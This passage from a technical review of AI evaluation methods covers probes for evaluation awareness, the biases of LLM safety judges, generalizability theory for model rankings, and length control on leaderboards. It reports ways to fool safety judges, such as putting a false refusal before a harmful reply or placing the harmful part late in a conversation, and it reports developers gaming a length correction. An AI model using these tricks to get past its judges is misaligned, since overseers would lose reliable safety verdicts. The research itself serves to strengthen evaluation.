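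A probe could have used length to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, because the benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the ShareGPT messages 113. Devbunova therefore sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bands and drew the same number of ShareGPT messages from each band, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind. The matching covered only the two kinds of prompt that the usual probe trains on. The rewritten messages were slightly longer and the MuTual lines shorter.

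An uncontrolled difference can hide an effect as well as create one. Some rewrites also contained an answer, because DeepSeek-V3 had filled in an "Answer:" line. The usual probe labelled 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before Devbunova removed these leaks, and 94–95% afterwards. Benchmark prompts don't normally include the answer, so the leaks probably made the rewrites look less like tests.

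The table shows the share of prompts that each probe labelled as tests, using activations from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Other layers gave similar results.

| Prompts | Context | Format | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC and GSM8K questions | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines | Test | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT messages | Deployment | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
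| Rewritten ShareGPT messages | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Changing the format while keeping the context fixed moved the usual probe's result by 94.5 points for deployment prompts and 98.8 points for tests. Changing only the context moved it by just 4.3 points in benchmark format and not at all in casual format. Formal language didn't explain the effect of format, since the probe still labelled almost none of the ShareGPT messages as tests when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in an academic tone without the benchmark layout.

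Training on all four kinds of prompt removes the advantage of relying on format, because each format then occurs with both labels. This training cut false alarms on rewritten messages from 94.5% to 7.2%. Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned to recognise context.

That conclusion is less secure than the finding about the usual probe. Devbunova tested the second probe on a held-out fifth of the same datasets. All the deployment prompts came from ShareGPT and all the test prompts came from elsewhere, so the probe could have succeeded by recognising the datasets. The MuTual result makes this likely, because the probe labelled every opening line of dialogue as a test even though such lines give little sign of being from one. The lines' shorter length could also explain that result.

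Neither probe labelled any of 920 harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench as a test. The model may represent blunt harmful requests as real misuse, but a probe that recognises only its training datasets would also produce this result. A better check would leave whole datasets out of training and test the probe on them.

The finding about the usual probe doesn't have this problem, because the prompts in both formats started as ShareGPT messages, but it comes from a single model and one simple kind of probe. The labels are also open to dispute. A question with four lettered options usually is a test, so a model that treats it as one is using good evidence, even if the content came from a user. The experiment therefore shows that a probe's high accuracy is poor evidence that a model recognises anything beyond format. It doesn't show, and Devbunova doesn't claim, that models lack evaluation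 awareness.

### Phrasing and order in safety judging

LLM judges are easier to test because a researcher can edit an answer and ask for a new verdict. In *How Safe is Your Safety Metric?*, Fandina, Choshen and colleagues (2024) built an early test by joining existing exchanges between a user and a chatbot. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o rate exchanges from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful). For each judge, they took 50 exchanges it had rated 4 or 5 and joined random sets of four. Harmful exchanges are still harmful when joined, so nobody has to label the result.

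GPT-3.5 rated 203 of 1,000 joined sets as safe, while GPT-4o rated only two as safe. But GPT-4o was very sensitive to order. When the sets contained 16 exchanges of mixed harmfulness, it rated 80% of them as safe if the safest exchanges came first, about 40% if the order was random, and 1% if the most harmful came first. Both judges are now old, but the same weakness would matter for any judge that has to rate a long conversation in which the harmful part comes late.

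*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested how phrasing affects 11 judges, all from 2024 or earlier, using 2,303 pairs of answers to safety-related prompts. In one test, the judge compared an answer with a copy that had an apology at the start, a fake source, a closing offer of help or longer wording, and the two should tie. The score is the share of comparisons the altered copy won minus the share it lost, averaged over both orders of presentation.

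In the other test, the judge compared answers from two models. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant altered all the answers from one model and measured how much that model's win rate changed. To test the effect of position, they swapped the order of the answers. A positive number in the last column means the judge favoured whichever answer came first.

| Judge | Apology, against its own copy | Longer wording, against its own copy | Apology, change in win rate | Position, change in win rate |
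|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | −25 | +15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o mini | +76 | −9 | +12 | −23 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | −12 | +10 | −29 |
| Command R | −49 | +8 | −8 | 0 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 0 | +1 | +13 |

The apology had a much larger effect when the two answers were otherwise nearly identical. Two models' answers usually differ in content as well, so the win-rate figures better show how much the apology distorts results in practice. A 15-point shift is still enough to reverse many comparisons between models.

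Longer wording changed win rates by at most 2 points, and most judges that reacted to it in the copy test preferred the shorter version. This contradicts the common belief that LLM judges favour long answers. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that the longer answers in earlier studies may also have been better.

Their own control also has a weakness. Command R wrote the longer versions, and in the printed example it changed the description of evidence for a conspiracy theory from "clear" to "irrefutable", so a judge that rates the longer version less safe may be right.

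A judge's agreement with human annotators didn't predict how well it resisted these changes. This makes sense if most safe answers in the annotated data contain an apology, because a judge that only looks for apologies will then usually agree with the annotators. Combining judges helped only partly. The best of three panels took a majority vote among judges with different biases, but apologies and position still affected it.

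The apology that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added said the chatbot could not respond, even though an answer followed, so it arguably changed the content as well as the tone. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) addressed this by separating additions that only change the tone, such as a disclaimer, from additions that make a new claim, such as a false refusal. They added nine fixed texts to 600 existing replies, half of them harmful and half refusals, and used a program to confirm that the original text of each reply was unchanged.

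Most of the eight judges changed few verdicts, but two had serious weaknesses. When a false refusal preceded a harmful reply, GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", while Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.4%. Llama Guard 4, a model built to filter unsafe content, changed 12.3% when the text began by mentioning a university course. Another filter model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, never changed more than 1.2%, below the 1.5% rate at which its repeated verdicts on unchanged replies differed.

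These rates need a comparison with random variation. DeepSeek-Chat changed up to 3.5% of its verdicts, but it was inconsistent on 4.8% of replies when it scored the unmodified versions three times, so Zhou and colleagues draw no conclusion about its sensitivity to phrasing. They also used McNemar's test, which counts only the replies whose verdict changed and tests whether more of them changed in one direction than chance would explain. With the false refusal, 58 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts moved from unsafe to safe and two moved the other way, a difference far beyond chance. With a few sentences of ethical reflection, the counts were 14 and 5. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time.

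The evidence that tone alone affects verdicts is weaker. Additions that changed only the tone altered 2.1% of correct verdicts for GPT-4o-mini and 1.7% for Llama Guard 4, compared with 6.2% and 5.3% for additions that made a claim. The tone-only rates are still several times the rates at which these judges gave different verdicts on identical inputs.

Rewriting the judge's instructions almost removed the largest effect. The original instructions already required GPT-4o-mini to grade content rather than tone, and to treat a refusal followed by harmful detail as unsafe. A stricter version that focused on whether the reply contained usable harmful content cut the share of changed verdicts from 19.9% to 1.7%. The model and the replies were the same, so the instructions must account for the difference. Taking a majority vote over repeated judgements reduced the share only to 18.2%.

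The false refusal changed GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 39% of harmful replies from Vicuna-13B, but on only 8% of those from GPT-4. Because the effect differs between models, false refusals could change the models' safety ranking even if all of them shared the habit.

### Checking that the score moves when it should

A judge that labels everything unsafe would pass all of these tests, because its verdict would never change. One judge in Zhou and colleagues' study was a simple program that looks for refusal phrases. None of the additions to harmful replies changed its correct verdicts. But when refusals began with "Here is the information you asked for", the program marked as unsafe all 287 that it had previously judged correctly. A robustness test therefore needs to be paired with a test in which the target property changes and the nuisance features stay fixed.

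Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave LLM judges the same records of AI agents at work with different versions of a safety policy. Some versions only rephrased the policy or moved its exceptions elsewhere in the text. Three annotators checked that each of these kept the original meaning, including what the policy forbids, whom it covers and who has to prove a violation. Other versions made the policy stricter or more lenient.

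Harmless rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the share that changed on identical reruns. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe, so the verdicts clearly depended on the policy. Given these figures, Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges respond with comparable strength to meaningful and meaningless changes seems too strong. The 9.1% may also be higher than in normal use, because they deliberately made ambiguous cases half of their sample from one benchmark, while such cases make up about 10% of the benchmark itself.

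These results came from smaller models such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. When the rewording was harmless, the larger GPT-5.6 Sol changed its verdicts no more often than it did on reruns without rewording. Weng and colleagues still classify 31% of its changed verdicts as unreasonable, because the cases were clear and the reworded policy was equivalent. However, these changes could be the same random variation that appears on reruns.

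A judge can also fail to change its scores when it should. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges new contextual information and different definitions of safety. The judges could learn from new information, but they rarely changed their evaluations when the context or definition conflicted with the standard of safety they already applied. A hospital that supplied its own definition could therefore get scores that partly reflect the judge's definition.

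Outside safety, Deviyani and Diaz (2025), in *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*, damaged the outputs of translation, speech-recognition and ranking systems, for example by deleting a word from a translation, and counted how often a metric scored the original higher than the damaged version. They damaged each translation and transcript in four randomly chosen ways, because a metric can be sensitive to one kind of damage and not another. ROUGE-1, for instance, counts shared words and ignores their order, so swapping two words never changes its score, though deleting one may. A safety researcher could similarly replace a harmless sentence in an answer with a harmful one of the same length and tone, using several kinds of harm.

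### Simulations with a known right answer

When researchers edit answers, they still have to judge whether the target stayed the same. In a simulation, they set the true values directly. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to test metrics of *identifiability*, the extent to which a learned representation recovers the factors that produced the data. Ideally, each number in the representation tracks one factor. For example, if one number inside a model tracked honesty and another tracked knowledge, a monitor could read the honesty number and ignore the other.

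The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the most common metric in the papers that Joshi and colleagues reviewed, used in 25 of 62. It correlates every number in the representation with every true factor, ignores the signs, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, and averages the correlations in that pairing. A score of 1 should mean that the representation has separated the factors.

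Joshi and colleagues drew factors from a normal distribution with a chosen correlation ρ and used a fixed formula to convert them into a representation. They used no model, so flaws in training couldn't affect the result. One formula only rescaled each factor, which kept the factors perfectly separated, and another mixed them. They then varied ρ without changing the formula. This doesn't change the quality of the representation, so a good metric's score shouldn't change either.

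Their algebra is easy to follow with two factors, Z₁ and Z₂, that each have variance 1. Let the representation consist of

R₁ = Z₁ + εZ₂ and R₂ = εZ₁ + Z₂,

where ε, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of mixing. The covariance of Z₁ with R₁ is 1 + ερ, and the variance of R₁ is 1 + ε² + 2ερ. Their correlation is therefore

(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ).

Z₂ and R₂ have the same correlation by symmetry, and no other pairing gives a higher correlation, so this is also the MCC. When ε = 1, the MCC is √((1 + ρ)/2), the same as the correlation between a score M = T + N and its target. The table gives the MCC for different amounts of mixing.

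| Correlation between factors (ρ) | No mixing (ε = 0) | Partial mixing (ε = 0.5) | Complete mixing (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In the last column, both numbers in the representation equal Z₁ + Z₂, so nobody could use them to tell the two factors apart. The MCC still approaches 1 as ρ rises, because the sum of two nearly identical factors correlates highly with both. In Joshi and colleagues' simulations, the MCC of a mixed representation reached 0.97.

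Two other common metrics avoid this error but have different problems. R², which measures how well a regression on the whole representation predicts the factors, stayed stable as ρ changed. But a regression can undo any mixing that preserves all the information, so R² can't distinguish a representation like the partially mixed one from a separated one. Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated factors, and it is suitable for testing whether the information is present. DCI-D, which measures whether each number helps to predict only one factor, penalises mixing, but it fell close to zero for mixed representations that had lost no information, so it could hardly distinguish them from useless ones.

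The simulations also included representations that should fail completely. MCC gave a perfect score to a representation that kept only one factor, because it averages only over the pairs it can match. In one setting, a representation of pure noise scored 0.83 when it had half as many dimensions as there were data samples. MCC picks the best match for each factor, so chance correlations raise its score, especially in small samples. Joshi and colleagues advise researchers to report the score of a random representation alongside the real one.

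The simulations use only hand-built representations and don't cover factors that take discrete values, such as yes or no. They therefore show which failures a metric can miss, but not how often trained models produce them. A researcher with labelled data can still measure how strongly the factors correlate before interpreting an MCC. If two factors correlate at 0.8, an MCC of 0.95 is no evidence that the model has separated them.

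## Working out how much of a score belongs to the model

Suppose rewording a prompt moves a safety score by five points. That hardly matters if the models differ by 40 points, but if they differ by three, the wording can decide which looks safest. It matters even more if the new wording raises one model's score and lowers another's. Anyone who wants to rank models therefore has to compare the effect of the wording with the differences between the models.

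*Generalizability theory* is a method for making this comparison. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed it in the 1960s and 1970s for educational and psychological tests.

### Splitting a score into its sources

Brennan's *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (1992) explains the theory with a writing exam in which several raters mark every student's essays on several topics. The topics and the raters are *facets*, or sets of conditions that the examiner could have chosen differently. For a language model, the facets include the prompt framing, the test items and the implementation (the code and settings that turn the model's output into a score).

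If every model answers every item under every framing, each score is a sum of separate effects:

score = overall average + model + framing + item + model×framing + model×item + framing×item + remainder.

The variance of each effect is a *variance component*. A framing that adds five points to every model's score contributes to the framing component but doesn't change the ranking. The model-by-framing component is an *interaction*, and it is large when model A beats model B under one framing but loses under another. The remaining variance contains the three-way interaction and random noise.

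The *generalizability coefficient* measures how reliably a study with k framings and n items ranks the models:

Eρ² = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mf)/k + σ²(mi)/n + σ²(r)/(kn)].

Here σ²(m) is the variance between models in their average score over all the framings and items the researcher would accept. The model-by-framing and model-by-item components are σ²(mf) and σ²(mi), and σ²(r) is the remainder. The coefficient is roughly the expected correlation between two runs of the study, each with new framings and new items. A common requirement is 0.80. A related coefficient, Φ, is used to judge a score against a pass mark. It also counts the framing and item effects as error, because framings or items that add five points to every model's score can put a model over the mark. With three topics and two raters, Brennan's exam has a coefficient of 0.74 and a Φ of 0.68.

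Suppose σ²(m) = 1, σ²(mf) = 4, σ²(mi) = 1 and σ²(r) = 4, and a researcher can collect 100 scored answers from each model.

| Framings (k) | Items, each under every framing (n) | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.48 |

With one framing, the 4 stays at full size, so the coefficient can't exceed 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20 however many items the researcher adds. More items only show more precisely how the models rank under that framing. Ten framings reduce the 4 to 0.4. Using 100 framings and a single item makes the opposite mistake, because it leaves the model-by-item component at full size.

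A researcher who uses only one framing also can't detect the problem. NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory* (2025) calls this "the problem of one": when a facet has a single condition, the researcher can't estimate its components, and the reliability figure is biased. In the example, the researcher would mistake the model-by-framing variance for real differences between models. They would estimate the model variance as 1 + 4 = 5 and the error as (1 + 4)/100 = 0.05, and report a coefficient of 0.99 instead of 0.20.

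### Thirty-six pairs of framings

Two studies of evaluation awareness disagree about whether larger models have more of it. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, measured 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that the score rises with size. They left out the Qwen models, which did not follow this pattern. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, measured 11 models, including Qwen 2.5. As model size increased, the score fluctuated in Qwen 2.5 and fell steadily in Gemma 2.

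Both studies used a probe that needs no training. The researcher averages a model's activations over prompts that indicate an evaluation, does the same for prompts that indicate ordinary use, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space. The researcher then uses AUC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well this direction separates other prompts into tests and ordinary requests. The score is the largest distance from 0.5 across the model's layers.

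The method doesn't specify how to word the prompts. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six framings that describe an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. The task text was byte-for-byte identical in every framing. The table shows the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for three of the pairs. All three use the same evaluation framing, which describes a trial that an oversight team is monitoring.

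| Ordinary-use framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent midway through a user's task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model behind a production API | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who wrote the first framing would report that awareness grows with model size, while one who wrote the third would report that it shrinks. Over all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. With only four models, a single model's score can produce a large correlation. In the last row, the whole decline is between the smallest model and the next, and the three larger models score within 0.002 of one another.

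Noël then divided the test items into four blocks and estimated the variance components. Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the score variance. For a study with one pair of framings and one sample of items, the coefficient was 0.018. With unlimited items it would approach only 0.021, which implies that the model-by-framing component is about 47 times the model component (1/0.021 − 1).

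With unlimited framings, the coefficient would approach 0.541 rather than 1, because this calculation keeps the four blocks of items, so the model-by-item error remains. By the same formula, reaching 0.80 would take about 14 blocks even with unlimited framings. Adding items therefore becomes necessary once there are many framings, although it is useless with only one.

The 36 pairs contain less independent information than 36 separate framings would, because each evaluation framing appears in six of them. Ignoring this overlap gives a coefficient of 0.629 for the full study, while treating the two halves of each pair as separate facets gives 0.257.

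The directions also depended on the framing. Across ten models, two directions built from the same pair but different halves of the items were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction). Directions from different pairs had a similarity of 0.37, or an angle of about 68 degrees.

In a separate analysis, Noël added 12 implementations as another facet. All 12 were consistent with the published description of the method, which does not specify which layers to include, which tokens to average over, whether to shorten long prompts or how to encode line breaks. Implementation accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. During the project, changing only the line endings once reversed the sign of a main result. Noël wrote all 12 implementations, so the percentage depends on which ones Noël chose to write, but Chaudhary and colleagues had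 found a similar effect. When they tried three chat templates (the formatting placed around a conversation) on one model, the default produced substantially higher scores than the other two.

### A control direction with no content

In the items that all three studies used for scoring, context and format vary together, which is the problem that Devbunova's two-by-two experiment addressed. The tests are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the ordinary prompts are real user requests. Noël found that a classifier that only counts words separates them with an AUC of 0.993. Many directions that respond to format will therefore score well above zero, and choosing the best of two or three dozen layers raises the score further.

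A fair comparison needs a direction that has no meaning but benefits from the same advantages. Noël built one from the paired questions that Manek had released. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two versions of question i, the real direction is the average of aᵢ − bᵢ. The control is

d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ),

where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. The random signs destroy the distinction between evaluation and ordinary use and leave everything else in place.

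This control scored between 70% and 116% of the published values for four Qwen2.5 models. Noël ran it with two prompt formats, because Manek's notebook contains both and doesn't record which one produced the published numbers. One model beat the control by two standard deviations with the first format and two others did with the second, so none did with both.

In an analysis of seven models, subtracting the control's score raised the generalizability coefficient from 0.123 to 0.484, but this didn't fix the metric. Two of the four Qwen2.5 models scored below the control on average, so the more reliable scores partly measured how far a model fell below a meaningless direction. A high coefficient is therefore evidence only that the scores are reliable.

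### The two published studies reconsidered

The upward trend in Chaudhary and colleagues' data remained after the only correction Noël could apply to it. Choosing the best layer inflates every score, and when Noël subtracted an estimate of that inflation, the correlation between score and model size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. The random-sign control would be a stricter test, but it requires running all 15 models again.

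Manek's main finding was that the layer where the probe works best was late in most of the smaller Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models and much earlier in the largest. Noël resampled the items and found that the best layer typically moved across 26% of the model's layers, and across 83% in the worst case, because many layers score almost equally well. The shift with model size may be real, but the best layer's position is too unstable to establish it.

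Noël attributes the opposite trends in the two studies to their prompts, but the experiment shows only that a change of framing could produce such a disagreement. Both studies appear to have built their directions from the same 203 contrastive questions, so the wording of those questions can't explain the disagreement. The studies tested different models and may have differed in chat templates or other implementation details. Two of the released score files also have their layer and item axes swapped relative to the rest, and the sign of one published trend depends on which orientation is correct. Noël has asked the researchers about this.

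### How many framings a comparison needs

Noël recommends about nine pairs of framings to reach a coefficient of 0.80. That figure assumes that models really differ as much as their published scores do, a spread of 0.102 across the four Qwen2.5 models. When Noël averaged each model's score over the 36 pairs, the spread was only 0.023. The published spread comes from one set of prompts, so it includes some of the interaction that the extra framings should remove. If the models differ only as much as Noël measured, no number of framings is enough to reach 0.80 with four blocks of items. For OLMo-2, another model family, the measured components give ten pairs. An analysis that treats the two halves of each pair separately requires 56 evaluation framings.

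Nine is therefore closer to a minimum than a target. Brennan's two-step approach is safer. Researchers first estimate the variance components in one study, then use them to choose how many framings and items to include in the study that will inform a decision. Noël also advises researchers to publish the score for every framing, the control's score and all the implementation choices.

### Objections to the 36-framing study

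The framings may vary more than the ones those researchers normally write, which would inflate the interaction. Noël answers that both published correlations fall within the range of the 36 pairs, but this is weak support because that range, −0.99 to +0.94, includes nearly every possible correlation. Noël concedes that the size of the framing component is specific to this set. The objection remains open, and framings collected from several research groups would give a better estimate.

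Framing has a much smaller effect on some benchmarks that score a model's answers. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared 15 models under several prompts. The typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Some models still moved by up to seven places in the ranking, because those in the middle had nearly equal scores. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) found that rankings were stable after averaging over many prompts. The 0.8% therefore can't be assumed to apply to other metrics.

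Four models are also very few for estimating differences between models. Noël repeated the experiment on six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2, and the correlation with size was again positive under some framings and negative under others. The coefficients were 0.067 for Qwen3 and 0.263 for OLMo-2, compared with 0.012 for Qwen2.5 in the same analysis. All are far below 0.80, but they differ too much for 0.018 to serve as a general estimate. The trend for each pair of framings was similar on separate halves of the items (a correlation of 0.87 after adjusting for the halved sample), so noise in the items doesn't explain the reversals, though this check can't make up for the small number of models.

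Noël gives no confidence interval for the coefficient, but the interval would probably be wide. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of software that organise a model's work. The coefficient for a combined safety score was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

Noël, the study's only author, used an AI research agent throughout the analysis. Noël released the code and results, recorded two predictions before looking at the relevant data, and reported that one failed. The paper also discloses that one threshold was changed after Noël had seen the result, and it returns to the original. These steps make errors easier to find, but they don't replace a replication by another group.

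Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, found a similar pattern with a different measure and newer models, though this is also one person's work. Eight models gave their preferences about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down, through five question formats with five repeats each. The format accounted for 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's. The coefficient was 0.348. Doubling the repeats would raise it to 0.378, doubling the formats would raise it to 0.516, and reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats.

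Those figures cover only five of the eight models, because the method needs a score in every cell and the other three, including Claude, gave too many unusable answers. Two of the formats also gave almost identical results (a correlation of 0.99), so the formats were less varied than their number suggests. The coefficients behind the average differed widely between outcomes. The coefficient was zero for the deletion of a model's weights and 0.894 for human oversight, which is high enough to compare models on that one question.

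## Adjusting scores statistically for a known feature

Averaging over more framings or items reduces effects that vary from one to the next, but it can't remove an effect that always shifts scores in the same direction. If a model always writes long answers and the judge always favours them, adding items only makes the estimate of the inflated score more precise. Researchers who can measure such a feature can instead estimate its contribution by regression and subtract it. Partial correlation does something similar for models' total scores, while the methods below work on individual answers.

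The best-known adjustment is for answer length in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of answer quality. The method isn't specific to quality, so researchers could also use it with a judge that decides which of two answers is safer.

### How length control works

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions like those people give chatbots. The model under test and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, answer each one. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo then gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. The benchmark's creators randomised the order of the answers but did not correct for the judge's preference for long answers, because people had shown a similar preference. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, it turned out that developers could exploit the judge's preference much further.

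Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For model m, baseline b and instruction x,

P(m wins) = σ[(θₘ − θ_b) + φₘ tanh(Δ/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ].

- θₘ − θ_b is the model term. It represents how much better the judge finds m's answers than the baseline's once the other terms are accounted for.
- Δ is the length of m's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. φₘ is the weight of length for this model.
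- γₓ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψₘ − ψ_b lets the effect of difficulty vary between models.

The terms add up on the log-odds scale, where 0 means an even chance. To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability for every instruction and average the results. This average estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's.

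In an invented example, the model term is 0.2, the difficulty term is zero, φₘ is 0.8, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61, and the predicted win rate is σ(0.81), or 69%. With the length term set to zero, the win rate is σ(0.2), or 55%, so most of the model's apparent lead came from length. An answer two standard deviations longer than the baseline's would have raised the win rate only to 73%.

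Dubois and colleagues chose this form partly so that the result still behaves like a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and swapping the model and the baseline turns a score of 55% into 45%. They estimate the difficulty of the instructions once, from all the models, and fit the other terms for each model separately. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the existing models' scores.

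The length weight, φₘ, comes from comparing instructions on which a model wrote more than the baseline with instructions on which it wrote less. Nobody has lengthened or shortened an answer to see how the judge's preference changes. If a model's answers are longer when they contain more useful content, φₘ will include some of the value of that content.

### What length control achieved

Dubois and colleagues asked six models to answer as concisely as possible and then in as much detail as possible. The table shows four of the models.

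| Model | Raw win rate, concise to detailed | Length-controlled, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 15.8% to 22.0% |

The adjustment cut the standard deviation across concise, ordinary and detailed answers from an average of 25% of the score to 10%. It removed nearly all of the variation for Mixtral, but Claude 2.1 could still gain 12 points by writing more, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap in points grew slightly. Some of the remaining difference may be deserved, since a model that tries to be brief can leave out something useful.

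The adjustment also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. The comparison covers 38 models and has a p-value of 0.07, so chance could explain the increase. The Arena ranking was not corrected for length at the time. Closer agreement therefore suggests that the GPT-4 judge liked length more than the voters did, but it doesn't show that the voters were indifferent to length or that they were right. Dubois and colleagues call the votes a "silver standard" for this reason. Agreement with a general preference ranking is even weaker evidence for safety scores, because *Style Outweighs Substance* found that the preferences of LLM judges did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

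The adjustment changed several rankings a great deal. An older version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Snorkel's preference-tuned Mistral model, which wrote more than twice as much, fell eight places as its win rate went from 34.9% to 30.0%. Dubois and colleagues think developers of open models may have been exploiting the judge's preference for length.

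A developer can exploit the correction too. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where the full answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The truncated answers nearly always lost and the full ones nearly always won, so a plain regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a high win rate at equal length. The adjustment raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They then added a penalty on large values of φₘ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model before length. This reduced the adjusted win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw one. Another correction averages the win rates on two groups of instructions, those where the model wrote more than the baseline and those where it wrote less. It did worse on this test, where the same trick raised its score by 40.8 points. None of these corrections is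 designed to stop other tricks, such as a fixed answer written to win on any question.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Human voters also respond to presentation. In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the model that turns votes into a ranking. The usual Bradley–Terry model gives each AI model a strength β and assumes that A beats B with probability σ(β_A − β_B). Style control makes this

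σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄),

where the z's are the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists. The leaderboard then ranks models on β alone. Li and colleagues divide each length difference by the combined length of the two answers, because 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer. Going from 20 tokens to 40 counts as 0.33, and going from 500 to 520 counts as 0.02.

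Length had by far the largest effect. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place.

AlpacaEval fits a separate length weight for each model, but style control fits one weight per feature and applies it to all models. Style control therefore deducts the same amount for the same extra length whether a model is padding its answers or giving a necessary explanation.

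The website, now called Arena, still uses the method. Arena's *FAQ* explains that it uses Bradley–Terry partly because such features are easy to add. The company has also released the code for its style-controlled rankings in a package, which LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, an independent tracker, labels the style-controlled version of the 28 October 2026 text ranking as the default view.

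The list of features has grown. Chen, Chiang and colleagues noticed that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive, so in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* they also adjusted for emojis and sentiment. Arena added two more features in May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, after it began turning some ordinary chats into votes between two models. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat, so Arena now fits a term for each preference.

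### Features that nobody measured

Each of these additions corrects a bias that was in the votes before the regression had a term for it. A regression adjusts only for the features it includes. Suppose voters like a confident tone and the regression includes only length. If confident models also write longer answers, the length weight will absorb part of the effect of tone. Otherwise, the whole effect stays in β and is mistaken for quality.

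An unmeasured feature can also make the correction too large. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation makes the answer both longer and better. The regression includes length but doesn't measure the explanation's value, so it attributes some of that value to length. They call their analysis observational and propose randomised trials to settle the matter. Arena gives the same warning about sentiment, because cheerful answers may also tend to be better.

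Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, study reward models, which score answers during training in place of human raters. They treat each reward as a true reward plus a bias that depends only on length, and estimate the bias from the average reward of answers of similar length. This works only under their explicit assumption that the true difference in quality between two answers averages zero, whatever their lengths.

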